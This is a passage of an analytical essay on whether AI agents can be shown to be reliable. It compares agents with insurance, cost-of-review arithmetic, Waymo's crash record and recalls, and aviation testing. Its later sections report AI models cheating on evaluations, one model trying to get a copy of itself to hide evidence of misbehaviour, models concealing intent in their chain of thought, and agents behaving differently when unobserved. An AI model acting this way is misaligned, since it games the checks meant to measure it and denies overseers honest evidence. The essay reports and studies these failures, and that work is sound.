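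Insurers could close this gap, but some have moved in the opposite direction. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. Other companies sell cover made for AI. In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began to insure firms against losses from AI tools that underperform, such as a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. One wrong answer would not be enough for a payout, so Armilla was in effect insuring a claim about the chatbot's accuracy rate, and it had to measure the initial rate before it could sell the policy.

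### How firms use agents now

Firms could reject these terms, or accept them only for work where mistakes matter little. The most detailed evidence on what they do comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025, and focuses on 86 survey responses about systems already in production or pilot use.

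These practitioners named reliability as their biggest difficulty. In the survey, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The firms had deployed agents anyway. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that they managed this mainly by limiting what the agents did:

- In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five.
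- About 93% of the systems served people and not other software, and just over half served the firm's own employees, who can spot errors before customers see them.
- Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks and did not let it plan its own.
- Some agents could only read data. One wrote reports on faults for engineers, and had no power to change the live system.

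Stopping after a few steps works because fewer errors accumulate. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will get ten in a row right about 90% of the time. If someone then checks the result, an agent that would usually fail at a hundred-step task can still be useful.

Human judgement also took the place of testing. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback and comparing versions in use. In the survey, 74% used people to evaluate outputs, though only 31 respondents answered the question. One team that automated insurance approvals learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays to patients' treatment. Some teams used a second AI model to score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts, and had the experts check a random sample of the rest.

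The study probably overstates how well agents work in general, because it looked at deployed systems and recruited many participants through the researchers' own networks. It is also a year old. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) lists more recent surveys that put the share of organisations with agents in production between 2% and 57%, depending on what each counted as production.

In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who attributed any effect on operating profit to AI also stayed the same, at 37%, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

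Mistakes have not deterred these buyers. CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI* says that in an earlier McKinsey survey, 51% of respondents reported at least one bad consequence from AI, and 30% reported inaccuracy. But firms that check everything an agent does may save little money, which could be one reason individual gains haven't shown up in profits. The survey can't establish this, because it doesn't report how closely the firms supervise their agents.

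### The expected cost of a failure

A simple calculation shows why a firm might accept a fairly unreliable agent. Let an agent complete a task correctly with probability *p*, and let each attempt cost *k*. A person can review the result at a cost of *h* and catches a share *q* of the errors. An error that gets through costs the firm *L*. The expected cost of a task is then:

Without review: k + (1 − p)·L

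With review: k + h + (1 − p)·(1 − q)·L

Suppose the agent costs $1 per task, a review costs $5, and the reviewer catches nine errors in ten and corrects them at no extra cost. An error might cost $100 when the agent processes a small refund and $10,000 when it pays a large supplier's invoice.

| Agent's success rate | $100 error, no review | $100 error, with review | $10,000 error, no review | $10,000 error, with review |
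|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $11.00 | $7.00 | $1,001 | $106 |
| 99% | $2.00 | $6.10 | $101 | $16 |
| 99.9% | $1.10 | $6.01 | $11 | $7 |

An employee who does the task alone for $20 and is right 99% of the time has an expected cost of $21 for the refund and $120 for the invoice. Even the 90% agent costs less in both cases, as long as someone reviews its work. On cost, then, the firm can accept occasional failure, and it needs to know only roughly how often the agent fails and how good the reviewer is.

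Review pays for itself when (1 − p)·q·L is greater than *h*. For the refund, the firm should stop reviewing once the agent is right more than about 94.4% of the time. For the invoice, the threshold is about 99.94%. The firm would need more than 5,000 trials without a failure to show that an agent had reached 99.94%, so even an ordinary office task can require a lot of evidence when the possible loss is large.

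The figures also help illustrate Karnofsky's worry that incentives trail off. If the firm doesn't review refunds, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% saves it 90 cents a task, and the next nine, to 99.99%, saves 9 cents. Each nine is worth a tenth as much as the one before, while on Barak's account each one takes many times more compute. Sellers still have reason to improve reliability, because they can spread that cost over many tasks and customers who trust an agent will give it work where errors cost more. But for any particular kind of work, customers will at some point stop paying for the next nine.

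Review weakens the demand for more reliable agents by making less reliable ones good enough. The firm that pays invoices would save $90 a task by switching from a 99% reliable agent to a 99.9% reliable one if nobody reviewed the work, but only $9 with review.

*L* also includes only the firm's own losses. If an error costs the firm $100 and costs a stranger $10,000 that he can't recover, the firm will choose as if the error cost $100 and run the 99% agent without review, at an expected cost to strangers of $100 per task. Rulings like the one against Air Canada make firms count more of the harm, as long as the victim notices it and can prove who caused it. The market argument is weakest where the harm falls on people who aren't customers, as many of the harms that worry safety researchers do.

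Expected cost is also a poor guide to rare disasters because errors can cluster. If every copy of an agent has the same flaw, a firm may go a year without an error and then have ten thousand in one afternoon. Its average cost could be the same as that of a firm whose errors are spread evenly, but it is more likely to go bankrupt.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

A firm can save more by reviewing only the cases where the agent is probably wrong. Suppose the agent that is right 90% of the time reports its confidence, and the 20% of refunds with the lowest confidence contain 80% of its errors. If the firm reviews just those, the expected cost falls from $7.00 to $4.80 a task. This saving depends on the agent's discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates its errors from its correct decisions. If its confidence were useless, the firm would in effect be reviewing a random 20%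 of refunds, and the expected cost would be $10.20 a task.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this approach on 16 AI systems with 750 questions from clinical audits. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and cases below a threshold went to a clinician. If *c* is the share of cases that the firm accepts without review, *a* the success rate on those, and *a_h* the success rate on the cases that go to a person, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

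R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

The team chose a threshold for each system on half of the cases and used the other half to check, with 95% confidence, that the arrangement met a target of 76%. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because its confidence better predicted its mistakes. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well the systems ranked their own answers, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would not know which system would need more staff.

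These percentages are rough. Some systems used only a few levels of confidence, so the team had few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and could qualify only if a clinician reviewed everything. Thresholds also tended to perform better on the cases used to choose them. When the team aimed for exactly the target on the first half of the cases, only 46% of the arrangements passed on the second half, compared with 95% when it aimed five points higher.

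Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that clinicians were right 90% of the time. No system did better than that even on its most confident answers, so no combination of system and clinician could be more than 90% reliable. Even to reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a clinician. Human review can therefore only partly make up for an unreliable system. A buyer who needs 99.9% reliability can't get it by combining a 73% reliable agent with a 90% reliable reviewer, however many cases the reviewer handles.

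### When nobody is watching

All of this depends on reviewers paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. Someone who approves one request after another stops reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own opinion. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

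This last shortcut can be risky. *DEMM-Bench* cites a study in which software project maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the score from automated tests. The maintainers found many problems that the tests had missed, and a tired reviewer who trusted the tests would have let them through.

Skills also fade when people don't use them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think this applies to AI agents, and suggest that firms rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and design software that makes them stop and think at important moments. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns older kinds of automation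 or people's accounts of their own habits. How fast a reviewer's catch rate falls as agents improve is still an open question.

In the invoice example, an agent that is right 99% of the time costs $16 per invoice if the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, and $56 if she catches only half. With an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer might see only one error a month and start to approve everything. If she catches only one error in ten, each invoice costs $15 with review and $11 without, so the firm does better to drop the review. A firm can therefore make a series of sensible decisions and end up with an unsupervised agent, without ever having shown that the agent was safe to leave alone.

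Longer tasks have the same effect. According to *DEMM-Bench*, the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late 2025 and early 2026, though most people still see results much sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends checkpoints based on an action's risk and reversibility, and looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

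If a firm follows this advice but has a person approve each important step during the trial, the record shows how well the agent and the person did together. To learn how the agent would do alone, the firm would also have to count the errors that the person stopped, because they would have become failures without that person.

Even OpenAI's own researchers often step in to help their agents. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The researchers evidently still find the agents worth using. But because they helped, the supervised agents' success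 rate doesn't show how often the agents would succeed if a buyer left them to work alone overnight.

Refunds are also a weaker substitute for reliability when agents work unattended. They are enough when the customer notices the mistake and can fix it with money or another attempt. A seller can refund 99 cents for a bad answer, but it can't take back a customer's confidential files once an agent has sent them to the wrong person. Unattended agents take more irreversible actions before anyone checks, so buyers can tolerate only a lower failure rate, even though failures are harder to catch.

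## What happens where a product must almost never fail?

Nobody would buy rides in a driverless taxi that could cross a city but killed a passenger every few thousand trips. When a company sells driverless rides, its claim that the car can drive has to include a claim that the car is safe, and it needs evidence for both. Defenders of the parity reply find their best examples among products that must almost never fail, because companies do sell driverless rides and airline tickets.

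Even products that must almost never fail don't have to satisfy a strict universal claim. Human drivers kill people every day, so the usual question about a driverless car is whether it kills fewer people per mile than they do. This is a claim about a rate, but the rate is so low that testers struggle to establish it.

### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. At 95% confidence, the formula behind the rule of three gives:

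n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

This is the best case, since it assumes the cars kill nobody. If they kill people as often as human drivers do, a tester would need to see about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

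Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove by test-driving alone that their cars are safe enough to release. They also pointed out that the better the cars become, the harder it is to measure how good they are. By their method, it would take about 176 billion miles of driving to estimate, to within 20%, the death rate of a car 95% less deadly than human drivers.

### Waymo's crash record

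Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, is the largest operator of driverless taxis. Its safety page reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about the distance in the 2016 calculation. Those miles came mainly from its taxi service, so Waymo gathered most of the evidence after releasing the product.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas.

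| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo had about three serious crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in so small a count, its true rate is probably less than a seventh of theirs.

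The company made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file. It also publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis, and journals have reviewed earlier versions of the analysis. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. The record also combines every version of the software, whereas passengers ride with the latest one.

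Waymo's record isn't enough to answer the question Kalra and Paddock asked. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and it doesn't report them as their own category. The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to support many conclusions.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's biggest recent problems have been on freeways. Because Waymo owns its cars, a recall usually means changing the software or limiting where the cars may go.

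| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 3,000 | Passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing down for flooded roads but not stopping |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones that were closed to traffic |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals |

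Several of the fixes didn't work. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May because of construction zones, recalled the cars in June and returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles told reporters that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo stopped freeway service in its other markets too.

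The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are asking whether the school-bus fix failed too, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated the cars. A claim that a fix works also covers cases nobody has tried, and Waymo seems to have been wrong about some of them.

Waymo's cars can have a good crash record and still fail repeatedly, because the crash comparison excludes freeways and counts a car that enters a closed lane only if it hits something. California's regulators stopped the service without waiting for a collision. They did so because the cars kept entering active construction zones, even though nobody could calculate a meaningful death rate from such incidents.

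### Aviation and the limits of testing

Aircraft designers work to an even lower rate. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, Navaie notes, they should keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. Regulators derived this from the accident record of roughly one serious airliner accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred possible catastrophic faults and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one per billion flight hours for each.

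By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show a failure rate below one per billion hours at 95% confidence. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log that many hours.

Two papers from 1993 explained why there is no easy way round this for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for *t* hours without a failure. Her chance of seeing it run for another *s* hours without one is:

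t / (t + s)

After 100,000 hours of testing without a failure, a tester should give only even odds that the product will run another 100,000 hours without one. To be confident about a billion hours, she would have to be nearly confident already, for reasons other than the test.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli explained why having two teams write the same program separately doesn't make such high reliability practical to test. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Testers can check that with about 300,000 hours per version, which 34 computers could run in a year. If the versions fail independently, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, well within the target. But if one failure in a thousand comes from a mistake that the two teams share, both will fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. To rule that out, testers would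 have to look for joint failures, which are almost as rare as the catastrophic failures that were too rare to test for directly.

### What fills the gap

Since testing can't establish the failure rate, aviation relies partly on design assurance, which is evidence about the system's design and development. Software engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they follow stricter procedures where a failure would be worse. This gives people good reason to trust the software without measuring its failure rate.

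Waymo uses a looser method. Before it releases new software, it lists the hazards, sets a standard for each and collects evidence that the cars meet it. Some of this evidence comes from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own driving software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

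Developers of a general-purpose agent can also list hazards and run simulations, but they can't trace requirements through a large neural network, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. Waymo's cars also use trained networks, so it is still possible to sell a dependable product without this tracing. But developers then have to rely more on simulation, and it is easier to simulate two cars meeting at a junction than everything a user might ask an agent to do.

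Redundancy protects mainly against parts that wear out. Two pumps seldom break at the same time, so an aircraft with a spare can lose one and land safely. But two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, as Butler and Finelli's argument implies, and two agents built on the same model will often make the same error. The most useful backup may be a different kind of system. Waymo's cars can ask a person for help in confusing situations, and an agent can do the same if it notices that it is confused.

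Companies can also restrict where a product operates. Waymo chooses the cities and roads that its cars use, and the places in its published record get almost no snow. When its cars failed to stop for floods, it first tightened the weather limits and updated the maps. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, recorded these changes as an interim remedy while the full remedy was still under development. In terms of a rate claim, the company made D smaller until it could support the claim again.

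This carries over well to agents that do one job, such as one that can only read and summarise fault reports, but badly to general-purpose agents, which are sold on their ability to take on new kinds of work. A firm could restrict a general-purpose agent until its behaviour was easy to predict, but the firm would then lose the flexibility it bought the agent for.

Staged exposure means letting a system face more risk as evidence builds up. Waymo expands through closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads, and operates in 15 cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Evidence about common harms arrives first. Waymo's researchers published a comparison after 7.1 million miles. At the rates in the table above, average drivers would have had about 27 injury crashes over that distance but only one or two serious ones,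 so the company could learn about injuries long before it could learn about deaths.

An agent's developer can also start with a few customers and easy tasks. But this method assumes that each stage is similar enough to the next to be a guide to it. Waymo's time on city streets didn't prepare its cars for freeway construction. A more capable agent might also behave differently once it could avoid being shut down, as Karnofsky worried, and no earlier stage would show that.

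Finally, operators count failures in service. This works for cars because a crash is hard to miss, federal rules require companies to report it, and miles are easy to count. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled the year before as it put more cars on the road, so the count alone would have been misleading.

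General-purpose agents have no obvious unit of use comparable to the mile in driving. A million spell-checking requests involve much less risk than a hundred bank transfers. Some failures also go unnoticed, such as a wrong figure in a report that people keep using, and for much of the work nobody knows how often people make the same mistakes.

### Can anyone write the specification?

All these methods are easier to use if engineers know what the system is supposed to do. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment" when Byrnes wrote the essay discussed below, has argued that people who worry about extreme risks from AI should stop rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. He wanted them to write a specification, however painful, and imagined hundreds of pages setting out how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error would be acceptable.

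Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that this can't work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could do what the most capable people do. Byrnes is an alignment researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, where colleagues built a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew what the package had to measure, how often, how accurately and in what conditions. They had a detailed model of how it worked and checked it against measurements from many tests. The package worked on its first real use, although they couldn't test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

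Byrnes then asks what specification someone would write for an AI that does what Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, knew how to run a modern cloud computing business. Such an AI is valuable because it works out what to do when nobody else knows, so nobody can write down the right action for each situation in advance.

Byrnes argues that limiting the specification to what the AI must *not* do, such as breaking the law, would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys even that. A clever system that follows the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while for one that follows their spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages.

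Achiam's position has more support than Byrnes allows. One commenter on the essay pointed out that much of the safety work on current chatbots already consists of writing long specifications, on topics from medical advice to requests for weapons. Another suggested making AI systems 99.99% reliable at narrow tasks, which could be a large part of a solution, though not all of it. Driving also supports Achiam's position. Nobody has a complete description of good driving, and the recall over hand signals followed a collision in which something briefly hid a police officer who was directing a Waymo. But Waymo could still write down the outcomes it wanted to avoid and measure how often they happened.

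Byrnes replied to the commenter that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that language models might become that reliable at particular tasks in particular situations, but thinks they are much weaker in strange situations. Gradual improvement doesn't reassure him either, because he expects a large gap between any safe test and a world with millions of highly capable AIs. He writes that someone who feared a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere would learn little of use from testing a bomb a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful.

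Byrnes thinks engineering rigour is the minimum needed to get a system right the first time in a new situation, but that nobody yet knows how to apply it to AGI. He suspects that a workable specification would describe the AI's motives rather than its actions. So he and Achiam agree about how demanding the standard should be, but disagree about whether writing down behaviour would help meet it.

Achiam's approach seems right for an agent that processes refunds, since a firm can list what the agent may do and decide what error rate to accept. Byrnes's objection gets stronger as the agent's job broadens and its situations differ more from those in the tests. Neither offers a way to tell when an agent has moved from the first kind of job to the second.

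### Measurable rates and survivable failures

A company that sells driverless cars or airliners is selling a capability, but its burden of proof is close to the one that safety researchers face. A few good examples are not enough to support a capability claim about these products.

The companies had a failure rate to beat, though, which made carrying the burden less like a safety researcher's task. Kalra and Paddock could do their calculation only because the United States counts road deaths and miles, and aviation regulators could set a target because they had records of earlier accidents. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy because alignment researchers have no such records, no agreed list of failures and no guarantee that the systems will behave tomorrow as they do today. Navaie thinks alignment researchers should still copy the principle behind the figure and demand stronger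 evidence where failures would be worse or harder to reverse.

The industries could also survive their early failures. Air crashes killed people, and investigators used the wreckage to make later flights safer. A Waymo driving in a closed lane is dangerous, but the company can pull its fleet off the freeway within days and try again. If a failure put a system beyond anyone's control, its developers would have no chance to fix it in a later version.

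Ambitious capability claims are also hard to support without a failure rate. If nobody can specify or safely test an AI that runs a company alone for years, a seller can't show that it will run the company well, just as a safety researcher can't show that it will do no harm. But a buyer who can afford to lose the company may take the risk anyway, even if other people would bear much of the harm.

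## What happens when a claim turns out to be false?

One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, but the consequences vary widely. A researcher whose training method fails on a new task gets a disappointing score and tries something else. A company that wrongly believes its system is safe may find out only after the system has done serious harm. Some people who work on AI safety think this is the real difference between the two fields. They think safety claims would need more evidence than capability claims even if both had the same logical form, because mistakes about safety do more harm and people notice them later.

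### How researchers find out they are wrong

Carlsmith's three kinds of research differ in how easily people can check them. Work that aims to raise a single score is the easiest. He thinks people also have a good record in ordinary science, because new experiments keep testing the answers and mathematicians can check each other's proofs. The record is worse in fields with weaker checks, such as neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments. It is weakest in conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism.

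This classification depends on how people can check a result, not on how much insight it took. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions.

Alignment researchers can also work on scores, such as a model's rate of cheating or flattery. Carlsmith sees some advantages for them in experimental work, since they can run experiments at the speed of computers, unlike biologists, and often need less compute than capabilities researchers.

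Carlsmith is also encouraged that the fields share some problems. A firm that wants AI to plan its strategy has to tell good plans from ones that merely sound good, and it may take years before the firm can judge them by its profits. Because so much valuable work depends on solving such problems, he expects companies to put a lot of effort into them and alignment researchers to benefit.

This is only partly reassuring, mainly because developers can repeat a failed training run but may get no second chance after a flawed safety argument. Help from other sciences could also come too late if companies automate AI research long before biology. Or developers might train systems on easily scored tasks until the systems' skills carried over to work that nobody can score well. Those systems would be much more capable, with a greater risk of scheming, that is, of deceiving people to gain power.

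### Tests that are too dangerous to run

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note Charlie Griffin wrote for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but if it doesn't, the patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not hold in a human body.

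Griffin then imagines three ways to train an AI system to make money. Developers could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading wallet, a real trading wallet, or a whole company by any legal means. Each option is closer to what the developers want than the last, but carries more financial and legal risk. The risk may rise gradually, though, and an irresponsible firm could probably get some useful feedback even from training the system on a whole company. Profit also helps developers evaluate work that is hard to judge on its own, such as a document on company culture. Similarly, a research idea that nobody can grade today can eventually be judged by whether it raises benchmark scores.

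Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the last step, because they can't release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), watch the catastrophe and then adjust its training. Safer substitutes may mislead them. For instance, rewarding an AI for alignment research that reviewers like could teach it to please reviewers. Griffin claims only that getting feedback on automated capabilities research is usually safe, not that the automation itself is.

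Alignment researchers can run a test like the virtual wallet by putting an agent in a simulated company and watching whether it steals. What they learn depends on whether the agent would act the same way outside the simulation. A scheming agent has a reason to wait until it is outside to steal, whereas a trading program has no reason to trade honestly with pretend money and dishonestly with real money. A capabilities team can also often test at the target size instead of relying on a proxy.

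### Mistakes that nobody catches in time

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about alignment researchers who wrongly believe they have succeeded, because those who know they have failed can at least hold a system back. Science has survived many mistaken beliefs. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, on little evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to drop the idea. The error probably wasted a lot of effort, but nobody's survival depended on correcting it by a certain date. Bowkis and colleagues add that this kind of correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

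They expect AI agents to make errors that are harder to catch than human errors. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a test of a model's honesty "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. If agents begin to design the metrics that other agents optimize, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that uses it.

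A numerical example illustrates their worry about papers that rest on the same assumption. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a system is safe. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. If the soundness of all ten depends on one assumption, they multiply the odds by about two.

Nearly all of this also applies to automated capabilities research, where an agent could invent a flawed benchmark and mislead a whole team. The case for a difference between the fields therefore rests on whether the team discovers the flaw in time to correct it. A capabilities team will probably learn of the flaw when customers complain or a later model disappoints, and it can then fix the benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues think that an alignment team might learn of its flaw only after someone had released a dangerous system. They support this by reasoning about how the work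 would go, since nobody has yet released such a system.

### Low stakes and catastrophes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar distinction in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about how the system behaves on average over a long time. Developers can then let the system make mistakes, train it on the results and wait for it to improve. Christiano splits the alignment problem into this part and handling catastrophes. Others, including awestover in *Low vs high stakes alignment*, call the two parts low-stakes and high-stakes alignment.

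He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and let k be how many decisions pass before developers can retrain the system on the results. Over T decisions, the system should fall short of a fully aligned one by no more than a constant multiple of:

ρ · k · √T

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks as the number of decisions grows. A hundred times as many decisions reduces it to a tenth. Christiano notes that mathematicians can prove such limits only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

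Suppose a large retailer retrains its refund agent after every 1,000 decisions, and no decision can cost more than $100. The agent can lose at most $100,000 before the retailer corrects it, which the retailer could survive. If the agent could also transfer the company's $50 million reserve, ρ would be $50 million, and retraining the agent wouldn't bring the money back.

Christiano's argument also depends on developers being able to score the decisions. If the refund agent wrongly pays out $100 in one case in 100 and the shop notices, the error costs about $1,000 before the next retraining. If the shop's checks miss that kind of error, retraining won't remove it, and it will cost about $1 million over a million decisions. A system can therefore do great damage without making any single disastrous decision. Christiano himself imagines a world where safeguards force any big change to happen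 in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and he thinks AI could still cause huge trouble there if people couldn't understand the pieces.

A later comment on Christiano's post suggests that existing techniques have more or less solved the low-stakes problem, which seems too optimistic given how today's models behave on tests.

### Safety failures that people notice

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

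The misbehaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI had detected and reported it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It credited OpenAI with monitoring the model's use inside the company and with not training the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Training a model to write nicer reasoning might only teach it to conceal its intentions.

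Users and testers find many safety failures like this one, often quickly, and developers change the training or add a filter. The claim that a chatbot is never abusive can prove false many times without anyone concluding that chatbots are too dangerous to sell.

But METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in an evaluation. Most capability faults don't raise this concern. If training runs stop breaking down, for example, developers don't have to wonder whether the breakdowns are being hidden.

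In an experiment Carlsmith cites, Baker and colleagues (2025) produced this effect on purpose by training a model not to express bad intentions in its chain of thought. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing that it meant to. Anyone who judged the training by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it had worked.

Outsiders also see only what developers show them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review its post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are simply getting better at evading monitoring, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

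### Capability errors that people miss

The cheating did more damage to the same evaluation's measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it caught the model cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
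|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's earlier estimate of a 131-day doubling time, progress of that size would take about 20 months.

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Undetected cheating would inflate the estimate. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR relied instead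 on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

Cheating complicates the idea that one success proves a capability. A success counts only if the system did the task, and evaluators may have trouble telling whether a model that cheats well did it.

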